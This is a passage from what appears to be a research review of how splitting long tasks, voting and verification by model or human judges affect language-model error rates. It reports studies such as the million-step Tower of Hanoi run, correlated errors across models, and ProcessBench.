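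Splitting the ledger into short sections wouldn't by itself fix those errors. Many of them were failures to recognise records from 150 or more steps earlier, and a worker who sees only the latest 50 records would need a list of earlier codes to recognise those. When Serval supplied such a list, errors in recognising duplicates fell, but the count, which had been perfect, was wrong in every run. A block of irrelevant text had the same effect on the count. Context that helps with one part of a leaf can therefore harm another.

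Handing a result from one worker to the next can also preserve an error. When Serval added 10 to the count in the model's own record, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. With a reminder of the true count before each later message, it returned to the correct count within two steps, but in a real task somebody would have to know the true value to give that reminder.

### A direct test of splitting

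Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, measured how errors grow with length and what happens when a model splits the work. Their tasks were moving every letter of a string one place along the alphabet, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics that combine according to a small fixed table. They tested up to five 2025 models on each task, without tools.

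If the errors at each position had been independent and equally likely, success would have decayed exponentially with length. Hou and colleagues rejected this for all 19 combinations of model and task (counting variants of a task separately). Outputs stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then deteriorated faster than exponentially. Splitting a task should help when errors follow this pattern. The length at which success fell to 50% ranged from 7 to 344 symbols. Each prompt contained ten problems, so the model wrote much more in one reply than these lengths suggest, which may have made it fail at shorter lengths.

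To predict the effect of splitting a task of length $N$ into $k$ parts, Hou and colleagues use

$$S_{\text{split}}(N,k) = \theta\,\left[S(N/k)\right]^k$$

where $S(N)$ is the chance of an entirely correct output of length $N$, and $\theta$ accounts for mistakes in joining the parts. The earlier example assumed that $\theta$ was 1. Hou and colleagues measured it on the Pauli strings, where each symbol can be multiplied separately but the answer also needs an overall factor collected from all the parts.

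Splitting worked well for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the parts were correct, the model joined them correctly more than 99% of the time, and the length it could handle with 50% success rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two parts, but only to 155 with three. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash joined correct parts correctly only 82% of the time with two parts and 76% with three. It also cut the string into three incorrectly about a quarter of the time. With splitting, Flash was no longer reliable even on short strings. Splitting did extend its range when Hou and colleagues ignored the overall factor, so the extra errors came largely from combining the factors.

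These tasks are about as easy to split as a task can be, and a short program would solve them all. When a task's parts depend on one another, even a strong model might make more errors combining the parts than it avoids by working on shorter ones.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known experiment on long chains of simple steps is in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.

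Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models' accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, around seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt didn't help, even though the model then only had to carry it out. The researchers concluded that reasoning models have basic limits in exact computation.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiment measured something else. Models failed another of the puzzles, River Crossing, with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, but those versions have no solution. Models also sometimes cut long lists of moves short on purpose. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that solves the 15-disk tower, several models wrote one with very high accuracy, though he ran few trials.

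Shojaee and colleagues then removed the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the towers with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Output limits don't explain the failures on smaller towers. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, eight disks take about 2,550 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before this limit and suggests that models stopped early anyway. But with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, whereas a model that merely stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list.

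A constant chance of error per move doesn't explain the results well. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, and in River Crossing it made only about four. Something about the puzzles besides the number of moves affected its accuracy.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) split the Tower of Hanoi puzzle into a series of separate requests. In each one, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the position reached so far and asked for the next few moves. The model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies that took turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

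Under the splitting condition, a part's error rate depends only on its size. In this experiment, a few moves in an eight-disk puzzle may have been harder than the same number in a three-disk puzzle, because the right move depends on a plan for the whole tower. The success rates alone can't show this, since a larger tower also has more stages at which the model can fail. But up to the size at which it began to fail, the model used more tokens per stage on larger towers, which suggests that the stages did get harder.

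A different split of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle might make the subtasks easier. The standard solution moves all but the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it. A worker who has the rule for the next move doesn't need a plan. The next section describes an experiment that split the puzzle into single moves and used voting to complete more than a million of them.

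Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found that the longest puzzles weren't always the hardest. Gemini solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. Splitting that puzzle by length alone would put the most effort into the longest versions rather than the hardest ones.

### What gets lost between the parts

Splitting a long document involves the same trade-off. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three sources of error when several models each read one section and another combines their answers: links between sections that no single model sees, mistakes in reading a section, and mistakes in combining the answers.

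Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and one section contains 1 and 9 while the other contains 2 and 8. Workers asked for the second-smallest number in their section correctly return 9 and 8, but neither returns 2, the answer for the whole list. Each worker has to return the two smallest numbers instead. In this case, the person or model that splits the task must understand how the parts will combine before the work starts.

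Xu and colleagues show that if a single model's loss grows faster than the length of a text, while the loss per section stays below some limit, splitting a long enough text gives a lower total loss, even with weaker models. In their experiments on retrieval, question answering and summarisation, weaker models that each read a section often beat GPT-4o reading the whole text. The proof only compares the two approaches. Errors in the split version still grow in proportion to length, so splitting can produce fewer errors than a single model and still be unreliable.

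There is also some evidence that a single chain of reasoning has a best number of steps. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) treats reasoning as a series of choices that narrow down the possible answers. It finds that adding steps increases errors if each choice already has few options, but reduces them, up to a certain number of steps, if each choice has many. In its tests on language models, errors fell and then rose as reasoning got longer, though the paper doesn't present this as proof of a best length.

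*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a related finding that the best length of reasoning shrinks as models become more capable. The formula $n^* = D\sqrt{a/f}$ would predict this if models improve faster on larger parts than on the easiest ones, because $a$ then falls while $f$ stays the same. But a model reasoning in a single chain can look back at its earlier steps, so these results may not apply to workers who see only their own part.

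### Repairing wrong parts

In all the formulas so far, a wrong part is final, which is far too pessimistic for puzzles where a model can check its progress. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) compared single answers with attempts in which models could check their work and change course. GPT-5.2's success rate on the same 84 puzzles rose from 20.2% to 56.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning gained much less, from 28.6% to 33.3%, so being able to repair errors doesn't help all models equally.

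If somebody catches and repairs a fraction $r$ of the wrong parts, the expected number of errors becomes

$$E(n) = (1-r)\,n\,e(D/n)$$

When $r$ is the same for parts of every size, repair lowers the number of errors without changing the best number of parts. In the example with the 2% floor, catching nine errors in ten would reduce the expected errors from 0.155 to 0.016, and four parts would still be best. If mistakes are easier to spot in smaller parts, $r$ rises as parts shrink, and the best number of parts is higher than the original formula gives.

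## Whether repeating and voting removes the remaining errors

In the calculations so far, a wrong part either stayed wrong or somebody had to find and repair it. Voting can correct a mistake without anyone finding it. Several copies of a model answer the same leaf separately, and the most common answer is used. How well this works depends on how many mistakes the model makes and whether it makes the same ones each time.

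### What a majority can remove

Suppose a model gets 1% of its answers wrong, with independent errors on every attempt. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong:

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

At an error rate of 0.03%, all 100 steps succeed 97% of the time, compared with 37% without voting. But if a fifth of the errors made without voting are systematic, the model gives the same wrong answer every time on 0.2% of questions. More votes don't change those answers, so all 100 steps succeed at most $0.998^{100} \approx 82\%$ of the time.

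| Attempts per step | 100 steps succeed, all errors random | 100 steps succeed, a fifth systematic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 3 | 97% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 82% |
| No limit | 100% | 82% |

Both models get the same score on a test that asks each question once, but asking each question twice shows the difference. The model with only random errors answers wrongly both times on one question in 10,000, and the other model does so on about 21 in 10,000.

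Real questions fall between these extremes. Let $q$ be the chance that a model gets a particular yes-or-no question wrong. As the number of votes grows, the majority's error rate on that question approaches zero if $q$ is below one half, and 100% if $q$ is above it. Voting can therefore increase errors. For example, if a 1% error rate comes entirely from 1.25% of questions, each of which the model gets wrong 80% of the time, a majority vote of three raises the error rate to 1.12%. When there are more than two possible answers, the model only has to give the right answer more often than any single wrong one for it to win with enough votes.

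### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for splitting a task as finely as possible and voting on every piece. The task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would make about 1,000 mistakes, and a single mistake counts as failure. Cognizant (2025), the company whose AI lab led the work, presents the method as a way to scale reliability instead of model size.

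Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without a separate reasoning stage, produced one move. The prompt gave the rules, the previous move, the current position and a procedure to follow. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move with another disk. The model returned the move and the resulting position, and both went into the next prompt.

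For every step, the system collected votes until one answer was three ahead of any other. The effect of such a lead is easy to calculate if there is only one competing wrong answer. Let $e$ be the error rate of a single vote and $k$ the required lead. Any sequence of votes that ends in a win for the right answer contains $k$ more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and this sequence is less likely by a factor of $(e/(1-e))^k$. The chance that the wrong answer wins is therefore

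$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-e}{e}\right)^k} \approx e^k$$

With a 1% error rate and a required lead of three votes, the chance of accepting a wrong answer at a given step is about one in a million, almost 300 times lower than with a majority vote of three. Each step takes only 3.06 votes on average, because the system asks for extra votes only when the first three disagree. With a 0.1% error rate, the chance falls to one in a billion, and the system should solve the whole puzzle 99.9% of the time if errors are independent.

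Meyerson and colleagues also discarded suspect answers, meaning any that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, and asked again instead of trying to repair them. About 1 in 1,000 short answers was wrong, but the error rate rose to around 10% for answers longer than about 700 tokens. In one of the longest answers, the model misread the position and then went over the same reasoning repeatedly until it reached the limit.

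Such answers were too rare to affect the average much, but the errors clustered on particular steps. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole puzzle. The actual number was much higher when the researchers allowed long answers and used a program that repaired bad formatting. Discarding suspect answers reduced the number.

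The full run made no mistakes. By the $3/N$ bound, this puts the error rate after voting below about three in a million for steps of this kind, far lower than any floor measured in the earlier sections.

One step still nearly went wrong, taking 18 votes. In the sample answers, the model sometimes read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, treated disk 14 as the top disk instead of disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto it. Two wrong answers made this same illegal move and differed only in how they recorded the resulting position, so the system counted them as separate answers. The right answer won, and more votes confirmed that it was the most common. The researchers found no apparent reason why a few steps were so much harder than the rest.

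### The cost, and why the steps were so small

With three or more votes per step, the run took over 3.1 million calls. The shortest answers in the first round were about 256 tokens long, so the total output was probably at least 800 million tokens. A short program can solve the same puzzle in seconds. Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a sample of steps and chose GPT-4.1 mini, although OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors. They estimate that this choice saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models.

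If every move has the same chance of error, as with the agents with a half-life in the previous section, splitting alone doesn't improve the odds of finishing. Splitting helps here because it lets the system vote on each move. Two long answers are unlikely to agree on every move, so voting on them takes many more attempts. According to the paper's formula, with one error per 1,000 moves, giving each call 1,000 moves would raise the total cost about 1.8-fold, and giving each call 10,000 moves would raise it about 15,000-fold. When each call makes a single move, the lead an answer needs to win the vote grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves in the task, so the total cost grows slightly faster than the number of moves.

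### What the known plan contributed

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish having the insight to solve a problem from executing a plan, and their main experiment tests only execution. The plan matters a great deal. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, but don't report giving it a plan, and it struggled at around eight disks.

The procedure gives every step exactly one right answer, which the researchers could calculate in advance. That let them measure error rates before the run, choose the required lead and count votes by exact match. The current position and previous move are also all the next worker needs.

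Most leaves in a code review lack these advantages. Two reviewers may describe the same flaw in different words, so somebody has to judge whether their votes agree, and that judgement can also be wrong. A yes-or-no question avoids that problem, but it puts all the wrong votes on the same answer. And if the split has left out a database query, voting on the other queries won't get it checked.

In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the model decide how to split a problem. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to divide a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, and other copies voted on the proposals and on the combined results. With enough votes, the system solved all the tested problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This shows that voting can also help with splitting and combining, at least when the problem has an exact answer and a familiar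 method. Meyerson and colleagues leave more open-ended tasks to future work.

For repeating and voting to work, the right answer must be likely to come up, and no wrong answer can be more likely. Whether ordinary leaves (the subtasks that aren't split further) meet this condition depends on how often models repeat the same mistake.

### Bias and variance in one model's errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models each question at least 30 times. They split the error into two parts:

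$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. The researchers use several versions of the formula. In one of them, the Brier score, a yes-or-no question that the model answers wrongly with probability $q$ has

$$\text{Bias}^2 = 2q^2, \qquad \text{Variance} = 2q(1-q), \qquad \text{Error} = 2q$$

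so variance makes up a share $1-q$ of the error. Hägele and colleagues call this share "error-incoherence". It is 99% for a question that the model fails once in 100 attempts, and zero for one that it always fails.

The share of error due to variance doesn't directly measure how many errors voting would remove. If a model gets a question wrong 60% of the time, 40% of its error is variance, but a majority vote over many answers would almost always be wrong. If it gets the question wrong 40% of the time, the vote would almost always be right, even though some of the error is still bias.

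Hägele and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini attempt GPQA's science questions repeatedly and averaged the probabilities it assigned to each answer, instead of counting votes. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. They note that repetition is often impractical when an AI acts in the world, because it can't undo an action and try again.

The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Hägele and colleagues say their most robust finding is that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. The comparison between easy and hard questions matters more for decomposition. The researchers sorted questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested reasoned about each one. They used reasoning length as a measure of difficulty because accuracy fell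 as reasoning got longer.

On the easier questions, larger Qwen3 models had less bias and less variance, but variance fell faster, so bias made up a larger share of the remaining error. On the hardest questions, variance's share of the error stayed level or rose, although that trend was noisy. The leaves of a decomposition are supposed to be easy questions, so a larger model makes fewer mistakes on them, but repeating and voting can remove a smaller share of those mistakes.

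Some of the apparent bias may come from wrong answer keys, which make a model that always gives the right answer look consistently wrong.

Hägele and colleagues also conclude more broadly that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. One published critique objects that incoherence is measured as a ratio, so a model can make hardly any errors and still score high. It adds that the ratio stayed level or fell as model size increased in most of the experiments, and that consistent mistakes by a weak model show a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal.

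Another critique is that the scatter found with long reasoning may be a property of the question rather than the model, because a long argument can make more answers seem plausible than a short one can. Hägele and colleagues compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question, but this doesn't rule out that explanation.

These objections weaken the predictions about future AI more than they weaken the conclusion about voting. Repeating a task and voting helps when the wrong answers vary and the right answer is the most common, whatever causes the variation. It doesn't remove a mistake the model makes consistently, whether or not the model has a goal.

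### Taking votes from different models

Votes from different models would help more if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with published answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong option:

| | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
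|---|---|---|---|
| Four-option questions | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Questions with up to ten options | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same underlying design. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared company and design. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

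Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If three quarters of the wrong answers to each four-option question fell on one option, two unrelated models would agree 59% of the time when both were wrong. So the 60% doesn't prove that models share flaws from their training. The agreement is still a problem for voting, since a tempting wrong option can win a majority whatever makes it tempting. Wrong answer keys could also contribute to the measured agreement, especially among accurate models, which would both give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

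These figures cover only questions that both models failed, so they don't show how often two models fail the same question. The measure in Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, uses all the questions. It compares the observed rate of agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the rate expected from independent models of the same accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

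$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For example, two independent models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 81% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, $\kappa$ is about 0.46. A $\kappa$ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version of $\kappa$ also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

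Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so choosing easier leaves may do little to make errors more independent.

Similar mistakes also make one model a less reliable judge of another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues likewise found that judges rated less accurate models too highly, because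 a judge that shares a mistake marks it as correct.

### Five models and a hundred genetics questions

Both comparisons used models from early 2025 or before. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested newer ones in February 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Each model answered 100 four-option questions once in English and once in Turkish. Only 23 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, and the models made no errors on 88 of the questions.

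The models made two or more errors on each of five questions, and the wrong answers to any one question were all the same. Asked for the smallest human chromosome, they chose chromosome 22 in five of ten attempts, but the right answer is 21. They also made the same mistake five times on a question about the probability that a woman carries the gene for a muscle disease. If each answer had an independent 2.3% chance of being wrong, the chance of five or more errors in ten attempts at a given question would be less than two in a million.

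The evidence that different models share errors comes mainly from those two questions. Each model answered each question only twice, so five errors on one question must come from at least three models. The other three questions had two errors each, which may have come from one model making the same mistake in both languages. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues call their analysis of shared errors exploratory because they chose it after seeing the data.

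Voting would still have cut the average error rate from 2.3% to 1%, with ties broken at random. A majority of all ten answers would have been right on 98 questions and tied on the other two. If the errors had been fully independent, the error rate after voting would have been close to zero.

Varying how a question is asked might make some errors less systematic. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote. In the genetics results, there were 18 cases where a model missed a question in at least one language, and in 13 of them it got the question right in the other. That is some encouragement, but each model answered only once per language, so ordinary randomness could explain the difference. A different kind of check, such as looking up a chromosome's length in a database or running a text search over code, may be more independent than another model's vote, but none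 of these studies tested that.

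## Whether judges notice mistakes in small pieces of work

Voting can remove some wrong answers without anyone inspecting them, but recursive reward modelling and debate depend on a judge. A model may be better at answering a leaf than at judging an answer to it, or the reverse. Researchers call the model that writes an answer the generator and the model that judges it the verifier.

A judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. If a generator gets a share $f$ of leaves wrong, and the judge accepts a share $m$ of the wrong answers and a share $r$ of the right ones, then the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

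$$\frac{fm}{fm + (1-f)r}$$

With $f = 2\%$, $m = 50\%$ and $r = 95\%$, this comes to 1.1%, so a judge who misses half the mistakes roughly halves the error rate. If $m$ is the same at every level of difficulty, fewer mistakes get past the judge on easy leaves only because the generator makes fewer mistakes there.

### Wrong programs that look right

Early evidence suggested that easier problems don't make mistakes easier to spot. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) had language models write short Python programs and kept the wrong ones that passed a weak check, such as passing at least 10% of a problem's tests. They mixed these "counterfeits" with an equal number of correct programs and asked models to tell them apart. CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, mainly because they accepted too many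 counterfeits. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time.

The researchers then grouped the problems by how often the judging model could solve them itself, and found that this was nearly unrelated to its accuracy at checking programs. In one case, GPT-3.5 approved a program that only compared the number of opening and closing brackets. When asked to write the program itself, GPT-3.5 produced one that correctly required each closing bracket to come after its opening one.

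The weak check had removed the most obvious failures, so the judges saw only mistakes that were at least somewhat hidden, on both easy and hard problems. Gu and colleagues note that a person could still easily spot many of them. The models are also more than two years old.

### Stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to catch

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated the effects of the problem, the generator and the verifier. (A different Zhou led the 2024 study of 32 models.) They used 15 models, including GPT-4o, as both generators and verifiers on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. They measured each problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average success rate on it, with 64 attempts per model.

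On easier problems, verifiers accepted more of the right answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. One reason is that verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are judging. On hard problems their own answer is more often wrong, which leads them to reject right ones. Such a mistake appeared in 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections on hard problems. Easier leaves should therefore produce fewer false alarms, but that doesn't reduce how many mistakes get through.

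Two versions of Qwen3 that reasoned at length before judging did catch more mistakes on easier problems in all three fields. Leading models now reason this way, so this result may better reflect how current judges perform, although it comes from only two models in one family.

Wrong solutions were much harder to catch when they came from a stronger generator. On the same set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators often contradicted themselves or made arithmetic slips, while strong ones were more likely to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

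A better generator may therefore improve the final result less than its error rate suggests. Suppose the weak generator gets 5% of leaves wrong, the strong one gets 1% wrong, and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers from either. With the catch rates above, 1.7% of the weak generator's accepted leaves would be wrong, and 0.9% of the strong one's. The strong generator makes a fifth as many mistakes, but its accepted leaves contain about half as many. These catch rates come from problems that every generator failed at least once in 64 attempts, so they may differ on easier leaves.

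Gu and colleagues found that counterfeits by stronger models were no harder to judge than those by weaker ones. Both results could be true if most of the extra mistakes that weak models make are obvious ones, which the weak check would have removed.

The benefit of a stronger verifier depended on how hard the problems were. On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose in line with the verifier's own ability to solve them. On hard problems, it soon levelled off or didn't improve at all. On easy problems, it rose steadily at first, then steeply among verifiers that could solve about 90% or more of the problems. This is a reason to use a strong judge even for easy pieces of work.

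### Finding the first wrong step

Some tests ask a judge to check each step of a solution, which is closer to judging leaves. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions to maths problems, from grade-school to olympiad level. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, if there was one. A model has to identify that step or state that every step is right. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

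| | GSM8K (grade school) | MATH (competition) | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH (olympiad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Judges generally did worse on harder problems. Part of the decline comes from length, since flawed solutions averaged 5.3 steps in GSM8K and 8.6 in Omni-MATH. If a judge had the same chance of misjudging every step, a score of 93% on five steps would become about 89% on eight. o1-mini's score fell to 82%, so length probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

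The experts also found hard problems more difficult to judge, even with a reference solution to consult. Among the flawed solutions that stayed in the test, the first three experts agreed on the earliest mistake in 67% of cases from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 48% of cases from the harder Omni-MATH. The other flawed solutions needed a fourth or fifth expert. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions because too few experts agreed. Experts who disagreed about the earliest mistake may still have noticed that something was wrong.

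Checking only the final answer misses many wrong steps on hard problems. In Omni-MATH, 52% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step, compared with 3.5% in GSM8K.

Developers also train models specifically to check steps. One of these, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, averages 78.3 on ProcessBench, while o1-mini, a general reasoning model, averages 87.9. Specialised checkers seem to be improving slowly. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* introduced a new one in September 2026 but still found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM the strongest overall in its comparison.

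A judge that scores well on ProcessBench may still judge stronger models' work poorly. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3 at finding the first mistake, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.5, down from 58.0 on ProcessBench. The best judge, GPT-5, scored 69.7. The new test had harder problems, stronger models writing the solutions and stricter marking, so the drop can't be attributed to difficulty alone. Weak judges failed mainly because they approved nearly every step.

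When gpt-oss-20B judged steps with little reasoning, a majority vote over as many as 16 judgements was hardly better than a single one, so most of its misjudgements were probably systematic. Letting the model reason for longer removed some of them and raised its score for labelling steps from 59.7 to 70.9.

Pandit and colleagues also conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, which is the assumption behind recursive reward modelling. When the three generators judged their own solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was almost always higher than the share they had solved correctly. But approving every step without checking would make the two shares equal, because the judge would be correct about exactly the steps that were right. The result therefore shows that these models judge better than they would by approving everything, which is a much weaker claim than that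 checking is easier than solving.

### Judging a step without the rest

In most of these tests the judge sees the whole solution, whereas the judge of a leaf may see only that leaf. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong step can look sound given everything before it and cause a visible contradiction only later. In a code review, for example, a judge might approve the claim that a function returns a customer's name, when it sometimes returns nothing. The mistake might become visible only at another leaf, where the program fails because of it.

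Wang and colleagues prove that a method that only judges whether each step follows from the previous ones cannot always detect the earliest such conflict. Their own method also checks whether each step supports the next one, then works backwards from any conflict to its likely source. They report that it outperformed other checkers in several fields. A decomposition scheme could do something similar by comparing neighbouring leaves, but somebody would then have to judge the connections between leaves as well as the leaves themselves.

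A judge can also reject flawed work for the wrong reason. The verdict would count as correct, but anyone who relied on the reason would repair the wrong step. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides data to test for this: five sets of long solutions, some sound and some flawed, with experts' notes on the errors. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, a constructed language. Leading models varied widely in their ability to criticise solutions, and experts outperformed even the best model on some combinations of task and dataset. The questions require specialist knowledge, so they are less like the small pieces of a well-split task than grade-school maths problems are.

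### People checking answers they can't easily judge

Recchia and Mangat also led the work on human judges in *Confirmation bias*, named after the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. The paper includes a new analysis of a well-known positive result from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Bowman's team suggested that questioning the model closely had helped.

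The new analysis covered 399 attempts at MMLU questions. People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. This suggests that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

A person who uses their own answer when they know it, and the model's answer otherwise, can score higher than either would alone without catching any mistake that takes real checking to find. Suppose the person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 82\%$ right. If the model improves to 99%, their advantage over the model shrinks to 0.4 percentage points, and every mistake on a question the person can't answer still gets through.

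The evidence that people used this strategy is indirect, because they may have written more messages when a question was harder. In a second task, about stories too long to read in the time allowed, the number of messages was not significantly related to accuracy.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 192 people and questions that few of them could answer unaided. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with a model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Others first read the model's arguments for both possible answers and were right 73% of the time, which didn't differ significantly from the model's score. According to the extended version of *Confirmation bias*, the arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong.

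People had much more time in the main experiment, which used 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban. The 106 participants, all freelancers in the UK, first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were usually but not always correct, and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Half of them also received questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

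Participants were right 74% of the time without the guiding questions and 73% with them, a difference that chance could explain. Each participant spent about 16 hours on research, at 20 minutes per question, but on average they did no better than if they had always accepted GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time.

Research increased participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many treated a lack of contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant, whose confidence in a wrong answer had grown, wrote: "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer". When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the guiding questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one.

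These judges lacked expertise, and the researchers tested only simple forms of help, so the results don't show that people would do as badly on small pieces of work they understand. People should have less need to defer to the model when the pieces are smaller, although in the 2024 study of 32 models they accepted too many wrong answers even to some easy questions.

### Trust after an easy mistake

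People might check later answers more closely if they lost more trust after a mistake on an easy task than after one on a hard task. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested for this difference in trust with 577 US adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success.

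Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. They differed little by difficulty, averaging 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones. Chance could explain that gap, and the estimate was precise enough to make an effect as large as 5 cents unlikely.

In the same experiment, however, errors on easy tasks did more than errors on hard tasks to lower people's survey ratings of how useful they expected AI to be. Anthis and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate after it failed on an easy task. Seeing such an error may therefore affect people's opinion of a system more than their behavior.

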